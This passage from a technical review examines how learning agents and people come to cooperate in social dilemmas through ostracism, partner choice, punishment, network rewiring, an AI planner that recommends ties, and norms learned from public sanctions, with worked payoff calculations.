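dx/dt = 2αx²(1 − x)² (bV − 2c)

where α is the learning rate. This gives the earlier condition that bV must exceed 2c.

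Let b = 10 and c = 1, and suppose half the agents cooperate 5 per cent of the time and half 95 per cent. The average is 50 per cent and the variance is 0.45² = 0.2025. An agent that cooperates in the first round has a 70.25 per cent chance of meeting cooperation in the second, compared with 50 per cent if it defected. The gain is 2.025, slightly more than the cost of 2, so cooperation grows. If the two halves instead cooperate 20 and 80 per cent of the time, the average is the same but the variance is only 0.09. The gain is then 0.9, less than the cost, so cooperation declines.

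Even in the first population, cooperation would soon stop growing. The bracketed term in the formula is the same for every agent, so all of them become more cooperative together, and the least cooperative half begins to catch up. By the time average cooperation has risen only from 50 to about 51 per cent, the variance has fallen to 0.2, where gain and cost balance.

The paper's stated bound of b > 4c, half what the two-round formula implies, would fit long episodes. For an episode of H rounds, the analysis guarantees growth if bV exceeds cH/(H − 1), which is 2c for two rounds and approaches c as H increases. The variance V is largest when half the population always cooperates and half never does, and the requirement on b then falls from 8c for two rounds towards 4c as episodes get longer.

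This guarantee doesn't cover the standard game, with b = 3c, at any length. Cooperation might still grow there, because the guarantee is based only on what an agent gains in the round right after it cooperates and leaves out the value of keeping a good partner for longer.

*Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) studies gradient learners in repeated games, where strategies can depend on past play. It finds that selfish learning through brief encounters in a large population can reverse the dynamics seen in stable pairs, and that with flexible partner choice it can produce optimal payoffs for everyone.

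### Keeping defectors together works too

In this model, Reverse Out-for-Tat supports cooperation just as well as Out-for-Tat, even though it breaks up pairs of cooperators and keeps pairs of defectors together. The table gives the chance that an agent's second-round partner cooperates, with the numbers for the population of 5 and 95 per cent cooperators in brackets.

| Rule imposed on everyone | Agent cooperated in round one | Agent defected in round one |
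|---|---|---|
| Out-for-Tat | m + V (70.25%) | m (50%) |
| Reverse Out-for-Tat | m (50%) | m − V (29.75%) |
| Always stay | m (50%) | m (50%) |
| Always leave | m (50%) | m (50%) |

Under reverse Out-for-Tat, an agent that cooperated gets a random new partner. An agent that defected keeps its partner if that partner also defected, and partners that defect tend to be less cooperative than average. Out-for-Tat gives cooperators better partners, while the reverse rule leaves defectors with worse ones. The learner responds only to the difference between the two columns, which is V under both rules. If everyone always stays or always leaves, the difference is zero and only the cost of cooperating remains.

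The equivalence holds only if the designer imposes the rule. An agent free to choose would have little reason to stay with a partner it expects to defect again. In both opting-out experiments, Out-for-Tat won in established partnerships.

### What chance adds

The formula describes average change and predicts that a population of identical agents, which has no variance, can only become less cooperative. Simulations that start this way can still end in cooperation, and the stochastic version of the analysis explains how.

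Real learners update on the partners they happen to meet and the moves that happen to be played, so two agents that start with the same x soon drift apart. This creates the variance that Out-for-Tat needs. A higher learning rate makes each update larger, so the population spreads out faster. In simulations where every agent began by cooperating half the time, raising the learning rate was enough to produce a cluster of cooperators, although the equations matched the simulations less well at high rates.

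Other simulations used 1,000 agents, with b = 3 and c = 0.1. In one set, the agents' starting probabilities formed a broad hump around 50 per cent, with a variance of 0.05. The gain from cooperating was 0.15 and the cost 0.2, so the average formula predicts that cooperation declines at first. But under both Out-for-Tat and its reverse, the population split into one cluster that nearly always cooperated and another that nearly always defected. Under the other two rules, defection took over. Because b was 30 times c, these runs do not show that chance would let cooperation survive in the standard game.

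Agents collect at the two extremes because the factor x²(1 − x)² is almost zero there, so an agent that almost always makes the same move changes very slowly, whatever the payoffs. At least one stable long-run distribution provably exists, but there can be several, and which one a population reaches depends heavily on where it starts. If the variance condition holds at the start and the learning rate is low enough, average cooperation will rise for a while, but the increase may not last.

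## Whether ostracism can start cooperation or only protect it

In the opting-out experiments, agents learned to leave defectors well before most of them learned to cooperate. *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado, 2023) found the opposite order. Its agents learned ostracism only when one of them already cooperated, and an agent programmed to ostracise defectors did not bring about cooperation.

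### Two agents and one connection

In this study, two Q-learners played the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, so mutual cooperation earned each agent 1, mutual defection earned 0, and a defector earned 2 against a cooperator, who lost 1. Each episode had ten steps and began with the agents connected. When they had an opportunity to rewire, each chose whether to connect, and they were connected only if both chose to. In any step without a connection, they didn't play and both earned 0.

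Each agent had one network for playing and another for connecting. Both networks took in the two agents' last moves, whether the agents had been connected, and whether they had been able to rewire in the previous step. The agents received no engineered reward.

Ueshima and colleagues varied how often the agents could rewire and whether one of them followed a fixed rule. An agent with a fixed rule for playing (always cooperate or Tit-for-Tat) still learned when to connect. An agent with the ostracism rule connected to a partner that had just cooperated and disconnected from one that had just defected, but it learned whether to cooperate. They ran each combination 15 times, for 200,000 episodes per run.

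| Fixed rule for one agent | No rewiring | Rewiring every second step | Rewiring every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Defection | Defection | Defection |
| Always cooperate | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation dips after about 100,000 episodes, then recovers |
| Tit-for-Tat | Most runs cooperate | Most runs cooperate, but more slowly | Cooperation comes quickly and lasts |
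| Ostracism | Defection | Defection | Defection |

The option to disconnect did not increase cooperation by itself. When Ueshima and colleagues switched off learning in the networks that chose connections, each agent chose at random, agreeing to connect about half the time. Both agents in a pair agreed, and so played, in only a quarter of the steps. These agents cooperated less than agents that could not rewire at all.

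### Why only a cooperator learns to ostracise

By the end of training, agents that always cooperated and could rewire at every step chose to connect 63.4 per cent of the time after their partner cooperated and 39.9 per cent after it defected. Tit-for-Tat players and pairs without a fixed rule chose to connect more than 80 per cent of the time, whatever the partner had done.

The payoffs explain the difference. Two connected defectors earn 0, the same as if they were disconnected, so a defector loses nothing by staying and gains 2 if its partner cooperates. A Tit-for-Tat player can protect itself by defecting, but an unconditional cooperator loses 1 in every game with a defector and can only protect itself by disconnecting.

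The payoffs also explain why the programmed ostraciser failed. Suppose it cooperates with probability p. A partner that cooperates to keep the connection earns 2p − 1 per step, while a partner that is cut off earns 0. Cooperating to keep the connection is therefore worthwhile only if the ostraciser cooperates more than half the time. But the ostraciser was also learning how to play, and like any other learner it soon defected, so its partner no longer had anything to lose by being excluded.

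Even the ostracism that cooperators learned was fairly weak. A partner that always wanted to connect would earn about 0.80 per step (2 × 0.399) by always defecting, but only 0.634 by always cooperating. These figures are averages over 15 runs, so ostracism may have been firm in some runs and almost absent in others, which would also fit the incomplete recovery of cooperation.

With rewiring at every second step, the cooperators wanted to connect only 32.7 per cent of the time after cooperation and 28.5 per cent after defection. Ueshima and colleagues conclude that agents need enough opportunities to rewire to become selective. A partner may also be able to exploit an ostraciser that judges only the last move. The ostraciser never acts on a defection made in a step when it can rewire, because the partner moves again before its next opportunity. A partner that alternates between cooperating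 and defecting would earn 1 and then 2, or 15 per episode, compared with 10 for steady cooperation. The cooperator would earn 1 and then −1, so it would gain nothing overall from the connection.

### Why populations learned in the other order

In the partner-selection experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, which had no fixed cooperator, agents learned whom to pick before they learned to cooperate.

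| | Ostracism study | Partner selection | Opting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| After avoiding a defector | No game, 0 points | A game with a chosen partner | A game with a random partner |
| Payoffs (both cooperate, exploited, exploiting, both defect) | 1, −1, 2, 0 | 3, 0, 4, 1 | 3, 0, 5, 1 |
| Visible when choosing | Both agents' last moves | Last move of every other agent | Partner's last move |

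The most likely explanation is that agents in a population have other partners. A defector can therefore gain by leaving another defector, even before many agents cooperate, whereas leaving in a pair earns only 0. The partner-selection experiment also held 20 games every round, so excluding one agent moved its games to another. In a pair, exclusion cancels the game, and the agents then learn nothing about the value of cooperating.

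Having more than one possible partner seems to matter more than population size, since Leung and Turrini got practically the same results with larger populations.

Variation among agents supports the same conclusion. Russell and colleagues showed that leaving defectors makes cooperation advantageous only if the possible partners differ in how cooperative they are, and an agent in a pair has only one possible partner. Ueshima and colleagues fixed one agent as a cooperator, providing the cooperative partner that a varied population can produce on its own.

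Exploration could also contribute. At an exploration rate of 0.05, the chance that a defecting partner has just cooperated by accident is only 2.5 per cent in a pair, far below the chance that at least one of 20 defecting agents has. Ueshima and colleagues did not vary exploration, so they cannot rule it out as a cause.

Differences in what agents could see are a poor explanation. Both agents in a pair know of every defection, and their networks also received their own last moves as input, unlike the playing networks in the 2020 experiment.

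Two other differences are harder to assess. The benefit of cooperation was twice its cost in the pairs and three times its cost in the partner-selection experiment. The paired agents also trained on stored experiences, some from when the partner behaved differently, while Anastassacos and colleagues discarded old experiences after every episode. Adding a third and fourth agent to the pair design and changing nothing else would test the main explanation directly.

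Both sets of results fit the view that exclusion works only if some agents already cooperate. In the populations, the first cooperators arose through random exploration. But agents can learn to exclude others before cooperation is common, if doing so gets them a better partner.

### When exclusion repays the excluder

Evolutionary models suggest another way for exclusion to arise early. In a public goods game, members of a group can pay into a common pool, which is multiplied and shared equally among everyone, including defectors, who paid nothing. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2012) compares contributors who fine defectors with contributors who shut them out of the sharing.

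In a group of five, each contribution costs 1, and the pool is multiplied by 3 and split equally. If everyone contributes, each member earns 2. A lone contributor gets back 3/5 = 0.6, so it loses 0.4, while each of the four defectors earns 0.6. Ostracism gives the contributor the option to exclude defectors at a cost of 0.03 each.

| Defectors excluded | Contributor's share of the pool | Contributor's payoff |
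|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 1.88 |

Defectors in groups without a contributor earn 0. A contributor that can exclude three or more defectors earns more than that, so its strategy can spread even when almost everyone else defects. If it excludes all four, this holds as long as each exclusion costs less than 0.5.

Punishment doesn't bring the punisher a larger share. If the contributor gives up 0.03 to fine each defector 0.5, it ends up with −0.52, while the defectors it fined still earn 0.1 each. With these numbers, punishers do better than defectors only when they make up at least about a quarter of the population.

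Punishers also compete with second-order free riders, who contribute but leave the punishing to others. These cooperators earn more than punishers when there are defectors to punish, so punishers decline whenever a few defectors appear. Excluders are better protected from second-order free riders because a cooperator in a group without an excluder has to share the pool with any defectors there. Under Sasaki and Uchida's formulas, excluders earn more than plain cooperators until they make up about 63 per cent of the population, and a population with 4.5 per cent excluders is enough to stop defectors from invading.

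Sasaki and Uchida's excluders always contribute, so this need not contradict the failure of the programmed ostraciser. A non-contributor would gain nothing by shutting out defectors, since there would be no pool to share. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* links the two behaviours in a similar way, because cooperating cells release cyanide, which harms cheats that cannot detoxify it.

The excluder's gain also depends on the type of game. Removing a free rider from a public good leaves the good intact for the others, but cutting the link between two players ends their cooperation along with the exploitation. The model also assumes that excluders can identify defectors at no cost. Sasaki and Uchida note that if monitoring has a cost, cooperators who don't exclude anyone do better than excluders, and full cooperation is no longer stable.

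### Excluding too late and too early

*Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) adds a monitoring cost and has the same group play an average of ten rounds. The contribution, multiplier and group size are the same as above. Excluders pay 0.1 for monitoring and 0.4 for each defector they remove. Excluded defectors keep what they have already earned but cannot play again.

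A lone excluder facing four defectors earns 18.3 over the whole game if it removes them in the first round, 1.5 if it waits until the eighth, and −0.9 if it waits until the ninth. In a very large population where excluders act by the eighth round, defectors replace cooperators, excluders replace defectors, and cooperators then replace excluders because monitoring lowers the excluders' payoff, so the cycle repeats. If excluders act in the ninth round, defectors take over.

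In a simulated population of 100, the share of plain cooperators rose slightly and then fell as exclusion moved to later rounds. Liu and colleagues comment that excluding too early may lead to only modest cooperation. But excluders also contribute, and their share changed in the opposite direction, while the share of defectors rose with later exclusion. Cooperators and excluders together were therefore most common when exclusion was immediate, which agrees with the paper's main conclusion.

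Exclusion can do more harm early on, while agents are still learning. In the Tit-for-Tat pairs, cooperation developed more slowly with rewiring every second step than with no rewiring. Ueshima and colleagues suggest that agents that disconnect early earn 0 whatever move they would have made, so they learn little about how to play.

### Punishment compared with partner selection

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested punishment in populations of five Q-learners, with and without partner selection. Each agent had a public reputation score, which rose by 1 when the agent cooperated and fell by 1 when it defected. With partner selection, agents used these scores to choose a partner for the next ten rounds. Depending on the experiment, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), a member of another pair (third-party punishment), or both after each game. Punishing a defector raised the punisher's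 score by 2, and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3.

Punishment took 3 points from its target and 10 from the punisher. In one version, an agent got 7 points back for punishing a defector, a net loss of 3, and no population learned to punish or to cooperate, even when agents could choose partners and a punisher gained reputation. In the other version, the agent got 12 points back, a net gain of 2, and every population learned to cooperate. This agrees with Sasaki and Uchida's account of costly punishment, but here an engineered reward made punishment profitable.

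In the version where punishing was worthwhile, third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and combining the two led to the most. But direct punishment produced the highest total reward, because agents learned to punish only defectors and punished less as defection became rare. Populations with third-party punishment continued to punish some cooperators, which lowered the rewards of both the punisher and the punished.

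Partner selection had a smaller effect. It raised cooperation somewhat and smoothed out cycles of rising free riding and subsequent punishment when added to direct punishment, but it slightly slowed the growth of cooperation when added to third-party punishment.

These results do not establish that punishment works better than partner selection, because Dasgupta and Musolesi did not test partner selection alone. The closest case is the version with costly punishment, where agents stopped punishing but could still choose partners, and all of them defected. That seems to conflict with the 2020 experiment, but the training may have been too short. It lasted 2,000 episodes, whereas mutual defection in the 2020 experiment did not begin to fall until about episode 2,500. The exploration rate for playing also fell to 0.01, the rate at which Anastassacos and colleagues' populations did not reach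 cooperation.

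## Networks in which agents change their ties

When there are only two agents, cutting off a defector ends the game, but an agent on a network can still play its other neighbours. In models of such networks, each agent plays everyone it is tied to, so a defector can exploit many neighbours at once, though any of them can cut the tie. Whether cooperation survives depends largely on how quickly agents can change their ties.

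### A race between changing ties and copying defectors

In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) simulated 1,000 agents with an average of 30 ties each. Half began as cooperators and half as defectors, and every agent treated all its neighbours alike. The hardest game they studied had the same payoffs as the ostracism study (b = 2 and c = 1), so a cooperator earns 1 from each cooperating neighbour and −1 from each defecting one, while a defector earns 2 and 0.

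These agents do not learn from their own rewards as Q-learners do. Instead, they copy one another. From time to time, a random agent compares its total payoff with that of a random neighbour and adopts the neighbour's behaviour with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (neighbour's payoff − own payoff)))

where β sets how much payoffs matter. If the two payoffs are equal, the probability is one half.

At other times, two neighbours review their tie. Two cooperators keep it. If a cooperator is tied to a defector, only the cooperator wants to leave. The same formula determines which agent gets its way, and the richer one is more likely to. A cooperator that wins redirects its tie to one of the defector's other neighbours. These neighbours are a good place to look for cooperators, because defectors seek them out too. If both agents are defectors, one redirects the tie.

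W is the rate at which agents change ties divided by the rate at which they change strategies. Each event is a tie review with probability W/(1 + W), and otherwise a chance to copy another agent's strategy. At W = 0 the network never changes, and at W = 4 tie reviews make up four-fifths of events.

With 30 ties per agent and b equal to twice c, cooperators took over the whole population once W exceeded about 4. On a fixed network, cooperation would need b/c to exceed the number of ties, in this case 30, according to an approximation that Santos and colleagues cite.

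At the start, about half of each agent's neighbours cooperate, so a typical cooperator earns 15 − 15 = 0 and a typical defector earns 30. Santos and colleagues set β at 0.005, so a cooperator copies a defecting neighbour with probability 0.54 and a defector copies a cooperating neighbour with probability 0.46. Defection therefore spreads slowly, while cooperators win 46 per cent of their disputes over ties and gradually replace defecting neighbours with cooperating ones.

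A cooperator that now has 25 cooperating and 5 defecting neighbours earns 20, while a defector with only 9 cooperating neighbours left earns 18, so copying now favours cooperation. If W is too low, defection takes over before enough ties have changed.

Ties don't have to change especially fast to reach the threshold. At W = 4, agents review roughly a quarter of the network's 15,000 ties, or about 4,000, in the time it takes each agent to get one chance to copy, on average. The threshold rises with the number of ties, because there are more to redirect. It also rises with β, because defectors' early advantage then counts for more.

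### What happened when people could change their ties

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, tested this idea with 785 people in 40 sessions, using networks of about 20 people. As in the simulation, a player who cooperated benefited all their neighbours equally. The experimenters reshuffled the network at random every round in one condition and kept it fixed in another. In the other two conditions, players could change their ties, rarely in one and often in the other.

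Cooperation stayed high in the condition with frequent updates and declined over time in all the others. Players tended to break ties with defectors and form new ones with cooperators. According to the Harvard Crimson's (2011) report on the experiment, selfish players often became isolated, and people who had refused to give were twice as eager to cooperate after a group excluded them.

*Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (Shirado, Fu and colleagues, 2013) varied the rate at which 1,529 people in 90 networks could change their ties. Cooperation was highest at an intermediate rate, a "Goldilocks" effect. When ties changed too slowly, people chose to have many ties, even to defectors. The simulated agents could not make this choice because Santos and colleagues kept the total number of ties constant.

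### A planner that recommends ties

Software can also help people choose their ties. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020) describes an experiment with 1,024 people in 64 networks, some of which included preprogrammed bots that intervened in people's choice of partners. With the bots, cooperation rose from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent.

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) let a program, which they call a social planner, learn which ties to recommend. Groups of 16 people played 15 rounds for real money, without knowing how many there would be. In each round, a player either cooperated with all their neighbours or defected against them all. Cooperating cost 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10, so b was twice c, as in the simulation above. The planner then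 received the network and everyone's latest choices, and recommended ties to make or break. Players could accept or reject each recommendation.

The planner needed far more practice than games with people could provide, so it trained with simulated players. Whether a simulated player cooperated depended on its random disposition to cooperate, how many neighbours it had and how many of them cooperated. Its chance of accepting a recommendation depended on whether the planner suggested making or breaking the tie, and on whether the neighbour had just cooperated. McKee and colleagues fitted this behaviour to data from people in the comparison groups.

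McKee and colleagues trained 30 copies of the planner from different random starting points, each for up to 50 million simulated rounds. The copies learned similar policies, and the team chose one of the best to test with new groups of people.

Cooperation began at 69.5 per cent on average across all the conditions.

| Condition | What players were advised to do | Groups | Cooperation in round 15 |
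|---|---|---|---|
| Static network | Nothing | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | Change a random 30% of possible ties | 13 | 57.0% |
| Cooperative clustering | Separate cooperators from defectors, then link cooperators, plus a few random changes | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | Follow the learned policy | 13 | 77.7% |

Only the trained planner raised cooperation above its starting level.

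### Defectors among cooperators

The trained planner nearly always recommended new ties between cooperators and always recommended breaking ties between defectors. It did not isolate defectors, though, and gave mixed advice on ties between a cooperator and a defector. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations per round to connect with cooperators in the first four rounds and 0.9 in the last four. The planner also became more likely to recommend breaking ties between cooperators and defectors as the game went on.

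On average, cooperators ended up with about six more ties than defectors. They made up 96.7 per cent of the densely connected core of the network, while defectors made up 61.2 per cent of its edge. But a typical defector at the edge had few neighbours, almost all of them cooperators. Assortment between cooperators and defectors was close to zero, whereas cooperative clustering produced positive assortment.

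To check whether this approach explained the results, McKee and colleagues wrote a simple planner that imitated it using only the players' choices and the round number. For example, it recommended breaking a tie between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8 per cent in the first round and 72.2 per cent in the last. In 14 new groups, it worked about as well as the trained planner.

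The trained planner's networks were also dense, which might have encouraged cooperation regardless of who was tied to whom. McKee and colleagues therefore tested a planner that produced a similar number of ties but ignored players' choices, and another that created as many ties as possible. Cooperation fell under both, steeply under the second.

### Why the defectors changed

The average defector never earned less than the average cooperator, so cooperation here cannot be explained entirely by defection becoming unprofitable, which is the usual explanation in experiments with ostracism. For example, a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 0.40 per round. A cooperator with ten neighbours, eight of whom cooperate, receives 0.80 but pays 0.50, so it earns only 0.30.

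McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity made cooperation contagious. However, in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) found that selfishness spread between neighbours in networks whose ties changed often, but cooperation did not. They hypothesise that people in such networks cooperate to attract new partners, whatever their current neighbours do. People could also have cooperated for this reason under the planner, which gave cooperators many more ties.

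Having few neighbours also made it cheaper to start cooperating. Someone with four neighbours pays 0.20 per round to cooperate, compared with 0.50 for someone with ten. McKee and colleagues did not test whether this affected cooperation.

Agents that learn only from payoffs might respond to the planner differently than people did. They have no sense of fairness or wish to conform, and they have little reason to cooperate while defectors earn at least as much as cooperators. People also began by cooperating about 70 per cent of the time, whereas the learning agents in earlier sections first learned to defect. The experiment shows that a planner can maintain and increase cooperation in a group that already cooperates often, which is easier than starting from almost no cooperation.

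The planner's designers rewarded it for a combination of the players' capital and the quality of its recommendations. Every time a player cooperates with a neighbour, the group gains 0.05, so the planner had an incentive to create many ties among people who cooperate. The players' own payoffs did not change, but someone has to design the planner's reward and give the planner access to the whole network.

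A later simulation study, *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), uses a planner to allocate shared resources instead of recommending ties. The planner takes into account how many ties each agent has, and the agents copy one another.

### Loyalty to defectors

Leung and colleagues studied loyalty on networks, replacing the central planner with agents that learned for themselves when to cut a tie. They used the model of Santos and colleagues, with 1,000 agents and b = 2c in the hardest game. Cooperation and defection still spread by copying, but the agents used Q-learning to decide about ties. They received no reward for making the group cooperate.

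When two neighbours reviewed their tie, each saw whether the other was a cooperator or a defector and chose to stay or leave. If either left, the program picked one of the two at random and gave it a new partner from anywhere in the population. That agent's reward was its payoff with the new partner, and the other agent received 0. If both stayed, each received its payoff from the existing tie.

Leung and colleagues call an agent loyal if it has learned to keep a tie whatever its partner does, a strategy called "always staying" in the opting-out experiments. Loyalty is harmless when the partner cooperates, but it lets a defector keep the neighbours it exploits. Defectors then continue to earn high payoffs, and other agents copy them.

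An agent's incentive to leave a defector depends on its own behaviour and on the share p of cooperators among possible new partners. A cooperator that stays with a defector earns −1. If it leaves, it has a 50% chance of getting a new partner, with whom it earns 2p − 1 on average, and a 50% chance of earning 0. Its expected reward from leaving is therefore p − 0.5, which is always better than −1.

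A defector that stays with another defector earns 0. If it leaves, it earns p on average, because it has a one-half chance of getting a new partner, who is worth 2p on average. When cooperators are rare, p is almost zero, so the defector has almost no reason to leave. With these payoffs, the immediate reward for leaving a defector is never lower than the reward for staying, although Leung and colleagues suggest that leaving may make an agent worse off. A more precise explanation is that loyalty survives because the agents cannot tell the two rewards apart.

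The timing also suggests that loyalty is partly a result of defection. At every value of W that Leung and colleagues followed over time, more than 90 per cent of agents learned Out-for-Tat early in the simulation. Where ties then changed too slowly, cooperation kept falling and some agents switched to loyalty, but loyalty disappeared where cooperation recovered. Leung and colleagues conclude that cooperation and the rule for cutting ties develop together and that neither simply causes the other. The title's claim that agents "need to unlearn loyalty" is therefore stronger than these results support.

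Cooperation needed a higher W when agents had to learn Out-for-Tat than when Leung and colleagues imposed it from the start, and the difference grew with the number of ties per agent. But when W was very high, imposing the rule reduced cooperation, because agents cut so many ties that some defectors ended up in isolated pairs. The model doesn't let an agent lose its last tie, so these defectors could neither leave each other nor find a cooperator to copy.

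Agents' readiness to cut ties can also evolve. Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties*, found that competition between cooperators and defectors produces an arms race in how quickly they adjust their ties.

### Learning both ties and moves

In *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, Weng and Lee (2025) gave each agent a separate set of Q-values for each neighbour, so it could learn to treat neighbours differently. In their networks, a few agents had very many ties and most had few. Cooperators formed clusters that separated them from defectors, and more frequent rewiring produced larger clusters. Moderate limits on rewiring suppressed cooperation, which fits the finding that agents must be able to change ties quickly enough.

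*Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks* (Fan, Leung and Turrini, 2025) removed copying. Its 100 agents learned both how to play and which ties to keep, using Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning. Two cooperators each received a reward of 3, and two defectors received 0. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector received 5 and the cooperator lost 1. Agents received no reward for making or breaking ties.

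Every agent began with a tie to every other agent. At each step, the program picked either two neighbours to play or two agents to review their tie. Neighbours saw each other's last move, and either could end the tie. Two agents without a tie knew nothing about each other and formed a tie only if both agreed.

Agents learned to defect in the first 500 episodes. Over the next 6,500, they increasingly learned Out-for-Tat and also began to accept ties with strangers. Tit-for-Tat then spread quickly, and from about episode 10,000 the population was stable and fully cooperative, with every agent playing Tit-for-Tat or always cooperating. In the control condition, with random matching, mutual defection became dominant. These results are averages over 200 simulations in which games and tie reviews were equally frequent.

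Agents in the opting-out experiments learned in the same order. In Fan and colleagues' network, an agent has many partners but plays them one at a time and can respond to each one's last move, so it can defect against a defector and cooperate with everyone else. The players in McKee and colleagues' groups had to make one choice for all their neighbours, so punishing a defector by defecting would also have hurt the cooperators around them. Leung and colleagues had expected cooperation to be harder for learning agents when defectors can exploit many neighbours at once, but Fan and colleagues' one-to-one games do not test that.

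## Learning what to punish from publicly observed sanctions

When a group shares one resource, such as a river that agents must clean before fruit will grow, defecting is a poor way to punish a defector because it also harms the cooperators. The group needs a sanction, an act that harms one individual, and its members have to agree on which behavior deserves it.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) tested whether agents can reach this agreement by observing sanctions. Their agents saw every sanction in the population but not one another's rewards or policies (a policy is the learned rule that turns what an agent sees into actions). Companies may want to keep their agents' rewards private, and people cannot broadcast theirs, but sanctions can be public, as when one driver honks at another.

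### Two games with several ways to cooperate

In the first game, Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents move around a grid with 384 berry sites. Berries are red, green or blue, and an agent can spend time replanting a site in another colour. At each step, an empty site grows a new berry with a probability of 0.0000025 times the number of berries of its colour. A field of one colour therefore produces three times as many berries as an evenly mixed one. Eight agents earn 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other eight earn 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other. All would gain from planting a single colour, but the two groups prefer different colours, and each agent does best by eating while others plant.

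The second game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, has two kinds of pollution, and apples grow only if the agents clean one kind more than the other.

In both games, an agent's colour reflects its recent behaviour. It takes on the colour of the berry it last planted or the pollution it last cleaned, and it can turn grey if it eats without working, so a grey agent is usually a free rider. Agents can also zap one another with a short-range beam. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second zap while the mark lasts deducts 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. Agents have selfish reasons to zap too, such as freezing a rival who is about to reach a berry.

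### The classifier and the engineered reward

An agent has an opportunity to sanction whenever another agent is in range. Vinitsky and colleagues count a zap as disapproval and a decision not to zap as approval. After each opportunity, every agent in the population receives the deciding agent's decision and the picture it saw just beforehand.

Each agent uses these records to train its own classifier, a neural network that takes in a picture and estimates how likely the group is to disapprove. A separate network chooses the agent's actions and receives the classifier's verdict as an extra input. The agent then earns or loses points for zapping in line with the verdict or against it:

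| Classifier's estimate when the agent zaps | Allelopathic Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more (disapproval) | +0.2 | +1 |
| Below 0.5 (approval) | −0.4 | −2 |

An agent that doesn't zap gets no points either way. The points are an engineered reward, since they are not part of the game. In Clean Up, one approved zap is worth as much as an apple.

Vinitsky and colleagues add this reward for two reasons. Learners that share no information usually fail to solve such dilemmas, and people seem to have an inner motive to punish what their group punishes, which the reward imitates. Punishing is also hard to learn because an agent that zaps a free rider gives up a step it could have spent eating, while the whole group shares the benefit. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents likewise did not learn to punish defectors until doing so increased their own reward.

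The experiments do not include agents that received the classifier's verdict without the reward for following it, so it is unclear from them how much of the improvement came from the verdict alone.

### What one sanction does

Suppose that, in Allelopathic Harvest, agent A has just eaten a berry and turned grey, and agent B zaps it. All 16 agents, including agent C on the other side of the field, receive B's picture of the scene with the label "disapproved". Until then, C's classifier had put the probability of disapproval in such scenes at 0.45, so C would have lost 0.4 points for zapping a grey agent. The new example raises the estimate slightly, and after several similar ones it reaches 0.55.

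C then meets D, another grey agent. Zapping D would now earn C 0.2 points, and over many such meetings C learns to zap. When zapped, D freezes for 25 steps and would lose 10 points if another agent zapped it soon after. Once D has planted a berry, it is no longer grey and others zap it less, so D learns to plant. C's zap is also recorded publicly, and the other classifiers train on it.

C uses the public records to learn whom to punish. D learns to comply only by being punished itself, though that punishment becomes more consistent because all the agents have trained on the same records.

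### When a norm formed and when it broke down

For comparison, Vinitsky and colleagues trained agents with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, A3C, but without the classifier's influence. They ran Allelopathic Harvest 20 times and Clean Up 10 times.

In both games, groups with the classifier earned a higher collective return, the sum of all agents' points, than the comparison groups. This return includes losses from zaps but not the engineered reward. With the classifier, the most common colour in Allelopathic Harvest came to cover more than half the field on average, and agents in Clean Up concentrated on one kind of pollution. Vinitsky and colleagues present the returns as learning curves without stating totals, and individual runs varied widely.

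Total zaps stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Clean Up, so the gains came from agents zapping different targets. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents were more likely to be zapped if they were grey or had planted the second most common colour than if they had planted the dominant one.

The norm lasted only if the classifier stopped learning after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. In Clean Up, when the classifier kept learning, collective return rose sharply and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Once agents stop breaking a rule, the classifier gets no new examples of violations and may stop classifying them as wrong. Alternatively, stray zaps at cooperative agents may train it to classify cooperation as wrong.

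Agents that learned only from sanctions they observed themselves still did better than the comparison groups, but worse than agents that saw every sanction. Setting both the reward and the penalty to 0.9 reduced returns slightly.

In a field that is almost all one colour, an agent has little left to replant, so a willing worker could turn grey and look like a free rider. In early versions, agents learned to recolour berries rapidly to avoid turning grey. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore made agents less likely to turn grey as the field became more uniform.

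### How a group comes to enforce a rule nobody wants

A rule can take hold even if agents seldom enforce it. Training gives zaps and missed opportunities equal total weight, however many there are of each, so the classifier predicts disapproval for any scene that makes up a larger share of the zaps than of the missed opportunities. Suppose agents have equally many chances to zap grey and coloured agents, and take 4 per cent of the chances to zap grey ones and 1 per cent of the others. Grey agents then account for 80 per cent of the zaps and 49 per cent of the missed opportunities. An accurate classifier predicts disapproval with probability 0.80/(0.80 + 0.49) = 0.62 for grey agents and 0.28 for coloured ones. Agents therefore earn a reward for zapping grey agents, even though they pass up 96 per cent of the chances to do so.

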